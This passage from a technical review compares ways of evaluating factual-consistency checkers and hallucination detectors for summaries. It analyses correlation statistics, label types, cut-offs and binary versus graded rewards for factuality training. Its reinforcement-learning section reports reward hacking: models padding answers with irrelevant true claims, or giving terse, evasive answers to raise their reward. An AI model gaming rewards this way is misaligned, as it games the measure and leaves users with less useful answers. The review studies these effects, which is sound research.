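Subtracting a group's average human score of 0.9 from a summary's human score of 0.8 leaves −0.1. Every score from the imaginary program equals its group's average, so the subtraction leaves 0 and the program gets no credit. The correction mattered for FEQA, a measure based on questions and answers. Its scores seemed to rise with the human scores over the whole dataset, but the relationship almost vanished within each group.

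After the correction, all the correlations were low:

| Measure | What it compares | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | the meanings of words in the summary and the article | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| FactCC | sentences with the article, by entailment | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DAE | grammatical relations with the article, by entailment | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | words in the summary and in a reference summary | 0.14 | 0.10 |
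| QAGS | answers from the summary and from the article | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FEQA | answers from the summary and from the article | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A Pearson correlation of 0.27 means the measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in human scores (0.27²). ROUGE-1 came close to FactCC without using the article. BERTScore ranked first by Pearson's correlation and FactCC by Spearman's, so the top measure depended on the statistic even though the labels were the same. The pooling problem remains, although these measures are now obsolete.

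Partial correlation also removes real differences between summarisers. It shows whether a measure scores a system's better summaries above its worse ones, but not whether the better of two systems gets the higher average score, which someone choosing between them needs to know.

Partial correlation can also go wrong when it uses ranks. Suppose one system gets one of its four single-sentence summaries right and another gets none of its four right, so their average scores are 0.25 and 0. Subtracting these averages leaves the first system's wrong summaries at −0.25 and the second system's at 0, so they get different ranks even though annotators judged them all equally wrong. If the measure also gives most summaries the same score, the ranks mainly reflect differences between the systems, which partial correlation is supposed to remove. This probably explains why OpenIE, a measure that matches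 simple statements in the summary and the article, had a Pearson correlation of 0.00 on XSum but a Spearman correlation of −0.45.

Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, repeated the test with language models, which rated each summary from 1 to 5 without explanation. The partial Pearson correlations were 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for PaLM-2. GPT-3.5 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.37 on circumstance errors, but its Pearson correlation was only 0.03, so the rank correlation may again be misleading. These correlations look poor beside GPT-4-turbo's balanced accuracy on FRANK in Song and colleagues' test. A newer model and a prompt that asks for reasons probably explain much of the contrast. But balanced accuracy doesn't correct for pooling the two collections, so part of GPT-4-turbo's score may come from telling them apart.

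### Which errors a measure responds to

Pagnoni and colleagues also used FRANK's error types to recalculate each partial correlation with one category of errors left out. If the correlation falls, the measure was picking up errors of that category. If it rises, those errors were making the measure look worse.

BERTScore's correlation came mostly from statements that can't be checked against the article, such as added information. It barely distinguished summaries with a wrong participant or event from correct ones. FactCC was the best measure for wrong events, participants and circumstances, but it was nearly useless for faulty links and pronouns, even though its training data included artificial pronoun swaps. DAE was the best for links and pronouns. It was therefore a better choice for detecting false causal claims than FactCC and BERTScore, although both ranked above it overall.

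The change in correlation also depends on how common an error is. Faulty links between statements made up about 3% of the errors in FRANK, so catching every one would raise a measure's correlation only slightly. The method shows which types of error most affect a measure's overall result on this dataset, but a developer would have to calculate separately what share of each type the measure catches.

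### Eleven checkers on long summaries

*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of binary and graded labels. It tests 11 checkers on four datasets of long documents and scores each checker against both kinds of label. Three are specialised models (AlignScore, InFusE and the small MiniCheck model). Four use large language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, FineSurE and the seven-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck). The other four are versions of the paper's own method, StructScore, which reweights the sentence scores of MiniCheck or Bespoke-MiniCheck according to the structure of the text.

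People had judged each summary one sentence or clause at a time. The graded label is the share of these units that are consistent, and the binary label is "consistent" only if all of them are. The researchers averaged each checker's sentence scores to score the whole summary. They compared these scores with the binary labels using AUC and balanced accuracy, and with the graded labels using Pearson's and Spearman's correlations.

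The last column below shows how similarly AUC and Pearson's correlation ranked the 11 checkers.

| Dataset | Summaries | Best by AUC (binary labels) | Best by Pearson (graded labels) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm, reports and scientific papers | 293 | StructScore with MiniCheck | StructScore with MiniCheck | 0.89 |
| UniSumEval, long texts from five domains | 980 | Gemini | Gemini | 0.99 |
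| Bills and medical papers | 200 | reweighted MiniCheck | Gemini | −0.18 |
| LongEval, stories and medical papers | 80 | InFusE | Bespoke-MiniCheck | −0.09 |

Choosing binary or fine-grained labels makes little difference on two of the four datasets, but can move a measure from best to worst on the other two. On bills and medical papers, Gemini had the highest Pearson correlation (0.54) but the lowest AUC (56.6%). On LongEval, InFusE had the highest AUC (96.5%) but the lowest Pearson correlation (0.72).

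The near-zero rank correlations are imprecise because they come from only 11 checkers, several of which are versions of one another. With 11 checkers, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.62 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the true relationship on those two datasets could be moderately positive or negative. Still, the individual reversals are large and have identifiable causes.

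Gemini's result comes from giving each sentence a yes or no. These summaries have only three or four sentences, so most of them get a perfect score. Suppose there are 20 summaries of three sentences each. Ten are consistent, eight have one wrong sentence, and two are entirely wrong. A checker gives the two entirely wrong summaries 0 and all the others 1. Its Pearson correlation with the graded labels is 0.85, because it catches the two entirely wrong summaries, which dominate the calculation. Its AUC is only 60%, because it misses the single errors and so can't separate those eight summaries from the consistent ones.

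On LongEval, the cause is a shortage of consistent summaries. The published AUCs fit a split of 5 consistent summaries to 75 inconsistent ones. Moving one of the five from the top of a checker's ranking to the bottom would lower that checker's AUC by 20 points, so InFusE's first place depends on how it scored five summaries. The Pearson correlations, by contrast, use differences among all 80.

### The 0.5 cut-off

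Balanced accuracy ranked the checkers differently again. On DiverSumm, GPT-4o had an AUC of 82.5% and a balanced accuracy of 53.2%, barely better than guessing. For MiniCheck, the figures were 88.1% and 55.3%.

The likely reason is that the human label follows the all-or-nothing rule, while the checker's score is an average, and Zhong and Litman counted a summary as consistent if that average was above 0.5. A ten-sentence summary with one wrong sentence averages 0.9, so it counts as consistent even though its label is "inconsistent". If a checker judged every sentence correctly in 50 consistent summaries and 50 with one wrong sentence in ten, it would give the consistent summaries 1.0 and the others 0.9.

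| Test | Result for the perfect checker |
|---|---|
| AUC | 100% |
| Pearson correlation with graded labels | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, cut-off 0.5 | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy, cut-off 0.95 | 100% |

Real summaries are close to this example. In DiverSumm, only 320 of 3,143 sentences contain an error, and most sentences in the summaries labelled inconsistent are consistent. Summaries of bills and medical papers show the same pattern. The published figures fit a set of 131 consistent summaries and 69 inconsistent ones, with Gemini passing all 131 and rejecting only 6 of the 69.

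Because of the mismatch, false alarms can even raise a measure's accuracy. AlignScore had the best balanced accuracy on DiverSumm, at 74.0%, but it flagged 1,388 sentences, more than four times the number that contain errors. The extra flags probably pulled the averages of many faulty summaries below 0.5, so those summaries were labelled correctly partly because of false alarms. The low balanced accuracies in this study are therefore weak evidence about binary labels themselves. A fair test would take the minimum of the sentence scores or choose the cut-off on separate data.

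Tang and colleagues chose cut-offs on separate data when they built AggreFact, the collection of nine annotated datasets described earlier. For every measure they examined, the best cut-off was higher for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum, so no single cut-off is best for both. On CNN/DailyMail summaries by the newest systems, SummaC's trained version ranked first of nine checkers with a separate cut-off for each dataset (70.3%) but fifth with a single cut-off (61.0%). QuestEval, a question-answering measure, rose from 63.7% to 70.2% with the single cut-off and ranked first. Cut-offs don't explain all the changes, because ChatGPT, which answered yes or no and needs no cut-off, fell from 66.2% to 56.3%. This is probably because the first calculation averages over datasets and the second pools them.

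### Pooling again

DiverSumm combines groups of summaries with very different rates of inconsistency, which is the problem partial correlation was meant to solve. Calculations from the published balanced accuracies show that 130 of its 147 summaries of government reports count as inconsistent, compared with only 27 of its 146 summaries of scientific papers. This is partly because the report summaries are longer, averaging 15 sentences rather than six. A program that scored every summary of a scientific paper above every summary of a report would have an AUC of 85% without checking any facts. Six of the 11 checkers scored lower than that.

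The results for each half separately look quite different from the pooled ones:

| Checker | AUC, pooled | AUC, reports | AUC, scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 88.1% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 61.9% | 79.6% | 74.8% |

MiniCheck did 26 points better than Bespoke-MiniCheck on the pooled data, but five points worse on reports and only two points better on scientific papers. Bespoke-MiniCheck evidently gave summaries of scientific papers lower scores than summaries of reports, and so got most comparisons between the two groups wrong. It was slightly better than MiniCheck at judging single sentences, with an AUC of 76.5% against 74.5%.

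Pooling distorts the graded results too, but less. MiniCheck's Pearson correlation is 0.57 in the pooled data, and 0.42 and 0.41 in the two halves. Bespoke-MiniCheck's is 0.35 in the pooled data, and 0.47 and 0.38 in the halves. Graded labels depend less on length, so they probably differ less between the two halves.

The agreement between AUC and Pearson's correlation on DiverSumm is 0.89, but this depends partly on pooling different types of document. The agreement is 0.99 for scientific papers alone and 0.41 for reports. It varies less on UniSumEval, where it ranges from 0.89 to 0.98 across the five domains.

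### Are graded labels more reliable?

Zhong and Litman conclude that graded labels are more reliable than binary ones for assessing checkers, unless the labels are very lopsided. Their main evidence is that checkers often rank differently under the two kinds of label. This shows that the choice of label matters, but not which ranking is right.

If a kind of label ranks checkers reliably, the two halves of a dataset should give similar rankings. The published results for each domain allow a rough test of this. On DiverSumm, the rankings from reports and from scientific papers have a Spearman correlation of 0.05 with binary labels and AUC, and 0.58 with graded labels and Pearson's correlation. On bills and medical papers, the correlation is 0.54 with binary labels and 0.27 with graded ones, so neither kind of label is consistently more reliable by this test. Checkers may be better at one domain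 than another, so these correlations could be below 1 even with perfect labels.

The labels for bills and medical papers are also poor. Two lawyers judged the summaries of bills, with a kappa of 0.17, and two doctors judged those of medical papers, with a kappa of 0.11. Both pairs agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. Averaging such judgements into a graded score doesn't make them accurate. If the annotators missed or invented errors, both rankings on this dataset are partly noise, and the disagreement between them is weak evidence for any conclusion.

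The design also suits graded labels, because both the labels and the checkers' scores are averages over sentences. FIZZ instead takes the minimum over atomic facts, so its scores should match binary labels better. This holds on LongEval, where FIZZ's AUC is 88.5%, slightly above MiniCheck's 86.9%, but its Pearson correlation is 0.55, far below MiniCheck's 0.80. A checker like FIZZ can therefore have a low correlation with graded labels and still be good at deciding whether a text contains any error.

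Zhang and colleagues suspect that people rate a summary as consistent if it is mostly correct. That doesn't settle the question here either, because the binary labels in all four datasets come from judgements of sentences or clauses.

The case for graded labels is strongest when one of the two binary labels is rare, as on LongEval, or when summaries vary greatly in length. This case is statistical and does not show that graded labels are closer to what a reader needs. Researchers developing a filter to stop every faulty summary should still test it against binary labels, using enough texts with each label and a cut-off chosen for that purpose.

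### False alarms and splitting into claims

Scores for whole summaries can hide how a checker fails. In the long texts from UniSumEval, 392 of 5,299 sentences are inconsistent. Zhong and Litman examined the best checker of each kind at the sentence level:

| Checker | Sentences flagged | Share of added information caught | Share of contradictory sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 904 | 42.5% | 29.1% |
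| FineSurE | 1,129 | 64.6% | 85.4% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, reweighted | 1,179 | 59.9% | 77.7% |

The annotators judged over 75% of the flagged sentences to be consistent. An editor who checked every flag would spend most of their time on consistent sentences and would still miss over a third of the added information.

Some of these alarms may be right. The researchers looked at the 200 sentences in DiverSumm that the most checkers got wrong, and 177 of them had the human label "no error". Many of those labels were doubtful. One sentence, for example, breaks off after "understand the implications of", yet annotators had accepted it. When nine out of ten checkers disagree with a label, the label is worth rechecking, but it may still be correct, since the checkers may share a weakness.

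A high rate of caught errors can be misleading unless false alarms are also reported. In tests by Tang and colleagues, ChatGPT caught 77% to 94% of the errors in XSum summaries, depending on their type, when it reasoned before answering. Its balanced accuracy on the same collection was only 50% to 61%, so it must also have rejected most of the consistent summaries.

Splitting summaries into claims didn't help much on these long texts. Zhong and Litman compared FIZZ and FENICE, which both extract claims and check each by entailment, with MiniCheck, which judges whole sentences. The table gives each checker's AUC, followed by its Pearson correlation.

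| Dataset | FENICE | FIZZ | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm | 80.0%, 0.36 | 87.9%, 0.54 | 88.1%, 0.57 |
| Bills and medical papers | 70.0%, 0.33 | 67.5%, 0.27 | 75.3%, 0.48 |
| LongEval | 92.0%, 0.82 | 88.5%, 0.55 | 86.9%, 0.80 |
| UniSumEval | 59.1%, 0.19 | 54.6%, 0.08 | 57.3%, 0.10 |

FENICE beat MiniCheck on two datasets and lost clearly on the other two. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, since the three methods also use different entailment models.

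*UniSumEval* used GPT-4-turbo to check summaries at three levels of detail. Rating the whole summary gave the highest correlation with graded human labels in six of nine domains, and checking sentence by sentence gave the highest in the other three. FActScore's method of splitting text into atomic facts came last in eight domains, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.10 across all nine. The paper attributes this to overlapping and incorrect atomic facts. On medical literature, whole-summary ratings had a correlation of −0.14, while sentence-by-sentence checking reached 0.55. An automatic measure therefore doesn't have to count sentences or facts to correlate with graded human labels, but counting sentences gave steadier results.

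### Newer summaries and narrow ranges

Most of the summaries in early benchmarks came from weak systems. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries in AggreFact came from systems older than the transformer, the design behind current language models. Tang and colleagues divided the summaries into three groups, which were those by these older systems, those by early transformers, and those by BART, PEGASUS and T5, the best systems at the time. The figures are balanced accuracies on CNN/DailyMail.

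| Checker | Oldest systems | Early transformers | Newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC, simpler version | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

QAFactEval is the best of these checkers on the oldest summaries and the worst on the newest. A single score for the whole collection would have favoured it for detecting errors, such as repetition, that newer systems rarely made. On XSum, performance did not clearly decline in this way, and several checkers did best on the newer summaries. The newest systems in this table date from 2019 and 2020, so the ranking is out of date, but the same problem has appeared with each later generation of systems.

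Zhong and Litman found it again when they divided UniSumEval by summariser. These are Pearson correlations with the graded labels:

| Checker | Summaries by older models | By open-weight language models | By proprietary language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

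On summaries by the proprietary models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1), only Gemini's correlation could be distinguished from zero. The researchers conclude that powerful models make subtler errors, which checkers can't detect.

Part of the fall may have a simpler cause, which is that the newer summaries vary little in consistency. *UniSumEval* reports that the average summary by these three models was 96% to 97% consistent. Suppose the human scores for older summaries have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a checker's scores have a correlation of 0.54 with them. The random error in the checker's scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.47. Now suppose that 15% of the newer summaries have one wrong sentence in five and the rest have none. Their average consistency is 97%, with a standard deviation of 0.07. With random errors of the same size, the correlation drops to 0.07 / √(0.07²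 + 0.47²), or about 0.15, even though the checker is no worse.

GPT-4o's actual correlation was 0.02. With roughly 330 summaries in this group, the margin of error is about 0.11 either way, so under these assumptions the narrow range explains most of the fall but perhaps not all of it. The share of errors caught is better evidence that the errors are harder to detect, because it doesn't depend on how much the summaries vary. On average, GPT-4o, Gemini and Bespoke-MiniCheck caught 64% of the added information in summaries by older models and 7% in those by proprietary models. They passed nearly everything in the proprietary models' summaries, including about 97% of the consistent sentences.

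Some of the missed additions are debatable. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a story explores themes of isolation and the ethical dilemmas of colonisation. The annotators marked this as information from outside the story, but many readers would call it a fair interpretation. If most errors in good summaries are like this, a checker's low score may reflect a disagreement about what counts as an error.

The way people labelled UniSumEval also complicates the comparison between checkers. While judging a sentence, annotators could see a language model's verdict and its reasons. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.28 without this help, 0.55 with the verdict and 0.63 with the reasons as well. Annotators overruled about 19% of the errors that the model reported, but found errors in only 2.6% of the sentences it had judged free of them. Labels that lean towards one language model's verdicts probably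 favour checkers built on similar models, which did much better on this dataset than specialised ones.

### Meta-evaluations in 2026

Several studies from 2026 examine how much results depend on the benchmark. Huang and Lane, whose span annotations are described above, scored detectors on the words they marked and on whether they identified the right sentences. The table shows average F1 over six tasks.

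| Detector | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 0.482 | 0.638 |

The Llama model was best at finding the exact words, while GPT-5-mini was best at finding the sentence. The Llama model's narrow lead is partly due to the data, since about 41% of the examples come from RAGTruth. GPT-5-mini's performance varied least across tasks, and letting it reason raised its word-level F1 from 0.425 to 0.498.

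As in the test on coding agents' answers, F1 can be high for a detector that flags everything. In one set of mostly one-sentence summaries, 91% contain an error, so a detector that flagged them all would score about 0.91. The top detector on that set, PsiloQA, scored 0.906, and Huang and Lane note that it labels nearly all such examples as hallucinated. On answers drawn from a supplied passage, where errors are rare, its F1 was 0.094. Balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem in both cases.

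*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) treats the human labels as open to correction. When a language model disagrees with the benchmark, people review the case and decide on a final label. This can correct many faulty labels with little effort, but it can't lower the model's measured accuracy, which rises if the reviewers side with the model and stays the same if they side with the benchmark. Cases where the model and the benchmark give the same wrong label are never reviewed. Estimating how many there are would require reviewing a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

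Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. A benchmark fixes where the errors came from, which unit people labelled, which kinds of error the labels distinguish and how the score is calculated. Changing any of these can change the score. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the matching metric and on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences.

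They also propose a score for cases where several span boundaries are reasonable. Its precision is the share of the detector's spans that lie wholly inside an annotated span, and its recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans. If an annotator marks "on 5 May" in the Harwick summary, a detector that marks only "5" gets full credit, but a detector that marks "5 May" when the annotator marked only "5" gets none.

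Belikova and Rykov tested the score by treating each human annotator of the English Mu-SHROOM texts as a detector. They compared each annotator's spans with the text that most of the other annotators marked, and then with the text that any of the others marked.

| Score | Against the majority | Against anyone's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of spans | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| F1 for characters | 0.653 | 0.568 |
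| The new containment score | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The annotator's spans are the same in every cell. The containment score rises with the broader reference because more of these spans fit inside it, while the other two scores fall. The researchers show that a detector can get a perfect 1.000 on the new score by marking one character inside every annotated span, even though this covers only 3.1% of the annotated text. They therefore recommend reporting the score together with a measure of overlap.

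The figure of 0.653 roughly indicates how well a detector can do on these texts. In Huang and Lane's tests, GPT-5-mini had a word-level F1 of 0.642 on the English Mu-SHROOM data. The two studies count text in slightly different units, but the detector seems to match the human labels about as well as one annotator matches the others. A later detector that scores 0.70 on the same texts may have learned where these annotators tend to draw boundaries without getting better at finding errors.

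## Where a yes-or-no score is the better choice

Some decisions have only two outcomes, however finely a checker grades the text. An editor either publishes a summary or holds it back, and someone assembling training data either keeps an example or drops it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores of its answers, doesn't require a yes-or-no score, but a strict score still has some advantages over partial credit.

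### Decisions about single texts

*TRUE* argues against testing checkers by system-level correlations, which compare each summariser's average score from the checker with its average score from humans. These correlations show whether the checker ranks summarisers well, but not whether it is right about any particular summary.

Suppose three summarisers produce 100 summaries each, of which 90, 80 and 70 are consistent. A checker gives every summary from the first system 0.9, from the second 0.8 and from the third 0.7, regardless of content. Its system-level correlation with human judgements is 1. But its AUC over all 300 summaries is only 0.64, and on the summaries of any one system it is 0.5, the same as guessing, so the checker would be useless to an editor who uses a single summariser.

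*TRUE* cites FRANK as an example of measuring correlation at the system level, which isn't quite fair, since FRANK's partial correlations compare single summaries. Even so, an editor can't work out from a correlation how many faulty summaries will get through and how many good ones will be rejected, because counting them requires yes-or-no labels.

*TRUE* also argues that machine translation adopted detailed error annotation only after years of progress, when coarse labels were no longer enough, and that text generation seemed far from that point in 2022. This second argument is weaker now because many systems have since reached that point. The argument about single decisions still holds because it doesn't depend on system quality. It also allows finer labels, as long as their publishers supply a rule for converting them into a yes or no.

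A filter can also make a yes-or-no decision from a list of errors, by rejecting every text for which the list isn't empty. In the tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, this worked better than asking a yes-or-no question.

### Choosing a cut-off by cost

A graded score needs a cut-off before anyone can act on it, and the best cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a text is consistent, *M* the cost of a miss (publishing a faulty text) and *F* the cost of a false alarm (holding back a good one). Publishing costs (1 − *p*)*M* on average and holding back costs *pF*, so publishing is cheaper when

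*p* > *M* / (*M* + *F*)

The cut-off is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.83 if a miss is five times as bad, and 0.95 if it is twenty times as bad. The table applies these cut-offs to 100 invented summaries, 80 of them consistent, with a penalty of 1 for each false alarm.

| Cut-off | Good summaries held back | Faulty summaries published | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 20 |
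|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 | 164 |
| 0.83 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 92 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 1 | 33 | 37 | 52 |

A shop that summarises product reviews might choose the first row, while a hospital might choose the last row, even though that would hold back 32 of the 80 good summaries.

*TRUE* instead picks the cut-off with the highest geometric mean of two shares: the inconsistent texts that a checker catches and the consistent texts that it passes. In the example, the means for the three cut-offs are 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75, so this method picks the second cut-off, 0.83, however harmful a miss would be. That is reasonable for comparing checkers, but not for choosing a cut-off in a hospital.

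The formula needs the probability that the whole text is consistent, so the share of its sentences that have support can't take its place.

A strict cut-off makes sense for training data because a wrongly rejected example can usually be replaced. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, apply a cut-off to parts of a text instead of the whole. They split each step of a model's reasoning into claims, calculate the share that web searches support, and label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The researchers use labels instead of the shares because, they argue, a cut-off is close to optimal when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and a language model learns to write words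 such as "reliable" more easily than exact numbers.

### Binary RAR

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a strict reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). It works as follows:

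1. For each training prompt, collect up to ten relevant web pages in advance.
2. Have the model write eight answers from memory.
3. For each answer, retrieve the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
4. Have a larger model, Qwen3-32B, read the whole answer alongside the passages and look for contradictions.
5. Give the answer a reward of 1 if there are none, and 0 otherwise.

The model is not given the passages during training, so it learns to make factually correct claims rather than to stay consistent with a document. The reward is more lenient than the all-or-nothing rule in one respect, because it does not penalise claims that the passages neither support nor contradict. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

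The main comparison is with VeriScore, a graded reward that splits an answer into claims and scores it by the share of them that the retrieved passages support. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025. The first three columns give the percentage of wrong claims in long answers. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having an LLM judge compare answers.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | Average of the two | AlpacaEval |
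|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

Chen, Asai and colleagues give both 76.2 and 61.9 as the starting rate for long answers. In their table, 76.2 is for biographies alone and 61.9 is the average over both datasets. The headline result of 45.8 against 51.7 is also for biographies alone. On WildHallucination, which covers a wider range of people, places and things, Binary RAR and VeriScore are practically tied. The difference in helpfulness is much larger, with AlpacaEval falling by 1.4% of its original value under Binary RAR and by 22.8% under VeriScore. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a clearer lead in accuracy, averaging 37.7% wrong claims against 46.9% for VeriScore.

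These results still use a graded measure of success, the share of wrong claims. Before training, the average biography had 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterwards it had 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. The model had dropped about three-quarters of its wrong claims and almost none of its correct ones. A binary label would have shown much less of this change, because biographies still had five wrong claims on average and most would probably still fail a yes-or-no test.

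A yes-or-no score gives "I don't know" the full reward on short questions because it contradicts nothing. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% with Binary RAR and to 43.6% with VeriScore. After training with Binary RAR, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions and was right on 40% of the rest, up from 22% of those it attempted before training. When the instructions ruled out declining, it was as accurate as before training. Some of Binary RAR's lead may come from how each reward treats refusals rather than from binary scoring, because "I don't know" contains no claims, so its share of supported claims is undefined.

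### How partial credit goes wrong

A model can raise its share of supported claims by padding an answer with true claims that nobody asked for, as in the Harwick example. Padding doesn't raise a binary reward, which stays at 0 as long as the answer contains a false claim.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this happen when they used VeriScore as a reward. In reply to "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model wrote that he is an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. They compared several versions of the reward on Llama 3.1 8B:

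| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The "share supported" is the number of supported claims divided by the total number plus one, which avoids dividing by zero. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 if it is supported, and an answer with nine supported claims and no others scores 0.9, so even this version favours longer answers. The relevance term adds a bonus if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's. It lowers accuracy by 1.6 points but more than reverses the loss of quality. Graded rewards can thus avoid most of the damage if they include something other than accuracy. The VeriScore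 reward in the Binary RAR study apparently had no relevance term, so the 22.8% fall in AlpacaEval shows the weakness of a plain graded reward rather than of the best available one.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and found that the reward does rise with the number of true but irrelevant claims. But training with it didn't visibly produce more of them. About 36% of the resulting biographies contained such claims, no more than with the other methods that produced long answers, where the figure was as high as 46%. The run used only a tenth of the original training, which may be too little for the model to learn to add irrelevant claims. The study did not test Binary RAR, and none of the five methods it did test substantially improved on the untrained model.

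A model can exploit a binary reward in a different way, by saying very little, since that is the safest way to avoid contradictions. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty for drifting from the original model too weak, the answers became short and uninformative and the AlpacaEval score dropped. Binary RAR therefore needs this penalty, just as VeriScore needs a term for relevance.

### Binary scoring or a different checker?

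Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward differ in more than their scales. Binary RAR's checker reads the whole answer at once and penalises only contradictions, whereas VeriScore uses the atomic-fact method and also penalises claims without support. Training with VeriScore also stopped after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, to limit the damage to other skills. To find out which difference matters, Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three rewards that fall between the two:

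| Reward | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if VeriScore is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | makes VeriScore binary | still sensitive to style, with less helpful answers |
| Share of claims without a contradiction | VeriScore penalises only contradictions | true but less relevant statements, and a lower AlpacaEval score |
| Rating from 0 to 10 by Binary RAR's checker | makes Binary RAR graded | answers drifted towards styles that the checker favours |

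The Binary RAR paper concludes that the method works because it judges the answer as a whole and scores it yes or no. The experiments only partly support this. The results are plotted without numbers, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributes. A VeriScore cut-off of 0.5 also differs from the all-or-nothing rule, because an answer can pass with almost half of its claims wrong, and padding can raise its score above the cut-off. The rating comes closest to isolating the effect of the scale because it uses the same checker, but the checker is told to rate mainly how confident it is that the answer contains an error, rather than how much of the answer is right. A cleaner test would give VeriScore's reward only when every claim passes, and change nothing else.

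Luo and colleagues trained four models with both rewards as baselines for their method. The scores combine the share and number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards are never more than 0.7 points apart, and neither makes much difference on Qwen3-8B, the model from the original study. The comparison probably favours VeriScore a little, because the score gives credit for detail, which Binary RAR doesn't reward. Researchers also tend to tune baselines less carefully than their own methods. Still, if binary scoring were in itself a much better training signal, this comparison should have shown some sign of it. The best evidence for Binary RAR is still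 a single study in which it reduced false claims without making answers less helpful. That study compared it with a graded reward that had no relevance term.

### Sparse rewards

A binary reward is hard to game because it is strict, but that strictness also makes it hard to learn from. Binary RAR's training method compares each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers get 0, none differs from the average, so the model can't learn anything from the reward on that prompt.

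If 2% of a model's long answers are free of error, the chance that a group of eight answers includes at least one error-free answer is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Binary RAR trains on 16 prompts at a time, so on average only two or three of them would give the model anything to learn from. With a graded reward, nearly every prompt would, because an answer with 12 correct claims out of 20 scores higher than one with 10.

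*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) analyses this problem for reasoning models that earn 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the probability of a correct answer is *p*, the reward produces no update with probability 1 − *p*, and the variance of the updates is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). As *p* approaches 0, this variance shrinks, but the standard deviation grows relative to the average update. The ratio of the two is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 7 when *p* is 0.02. Li and Ng call the variance extremely high when *p* is small, which is true only in this relative sense. They also show that the reward does not move a model that always gives the same wrong answer towards a better one.

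The problem is probably milder for Binary RAR than the 2% example suggests, because unsupported additions, vague answers and refusals can all earn a 1. But it remains, and Chen, Asai and colleagues decided against using the binary reward to select examples for their other training methods because so many prompts made that inefficient.

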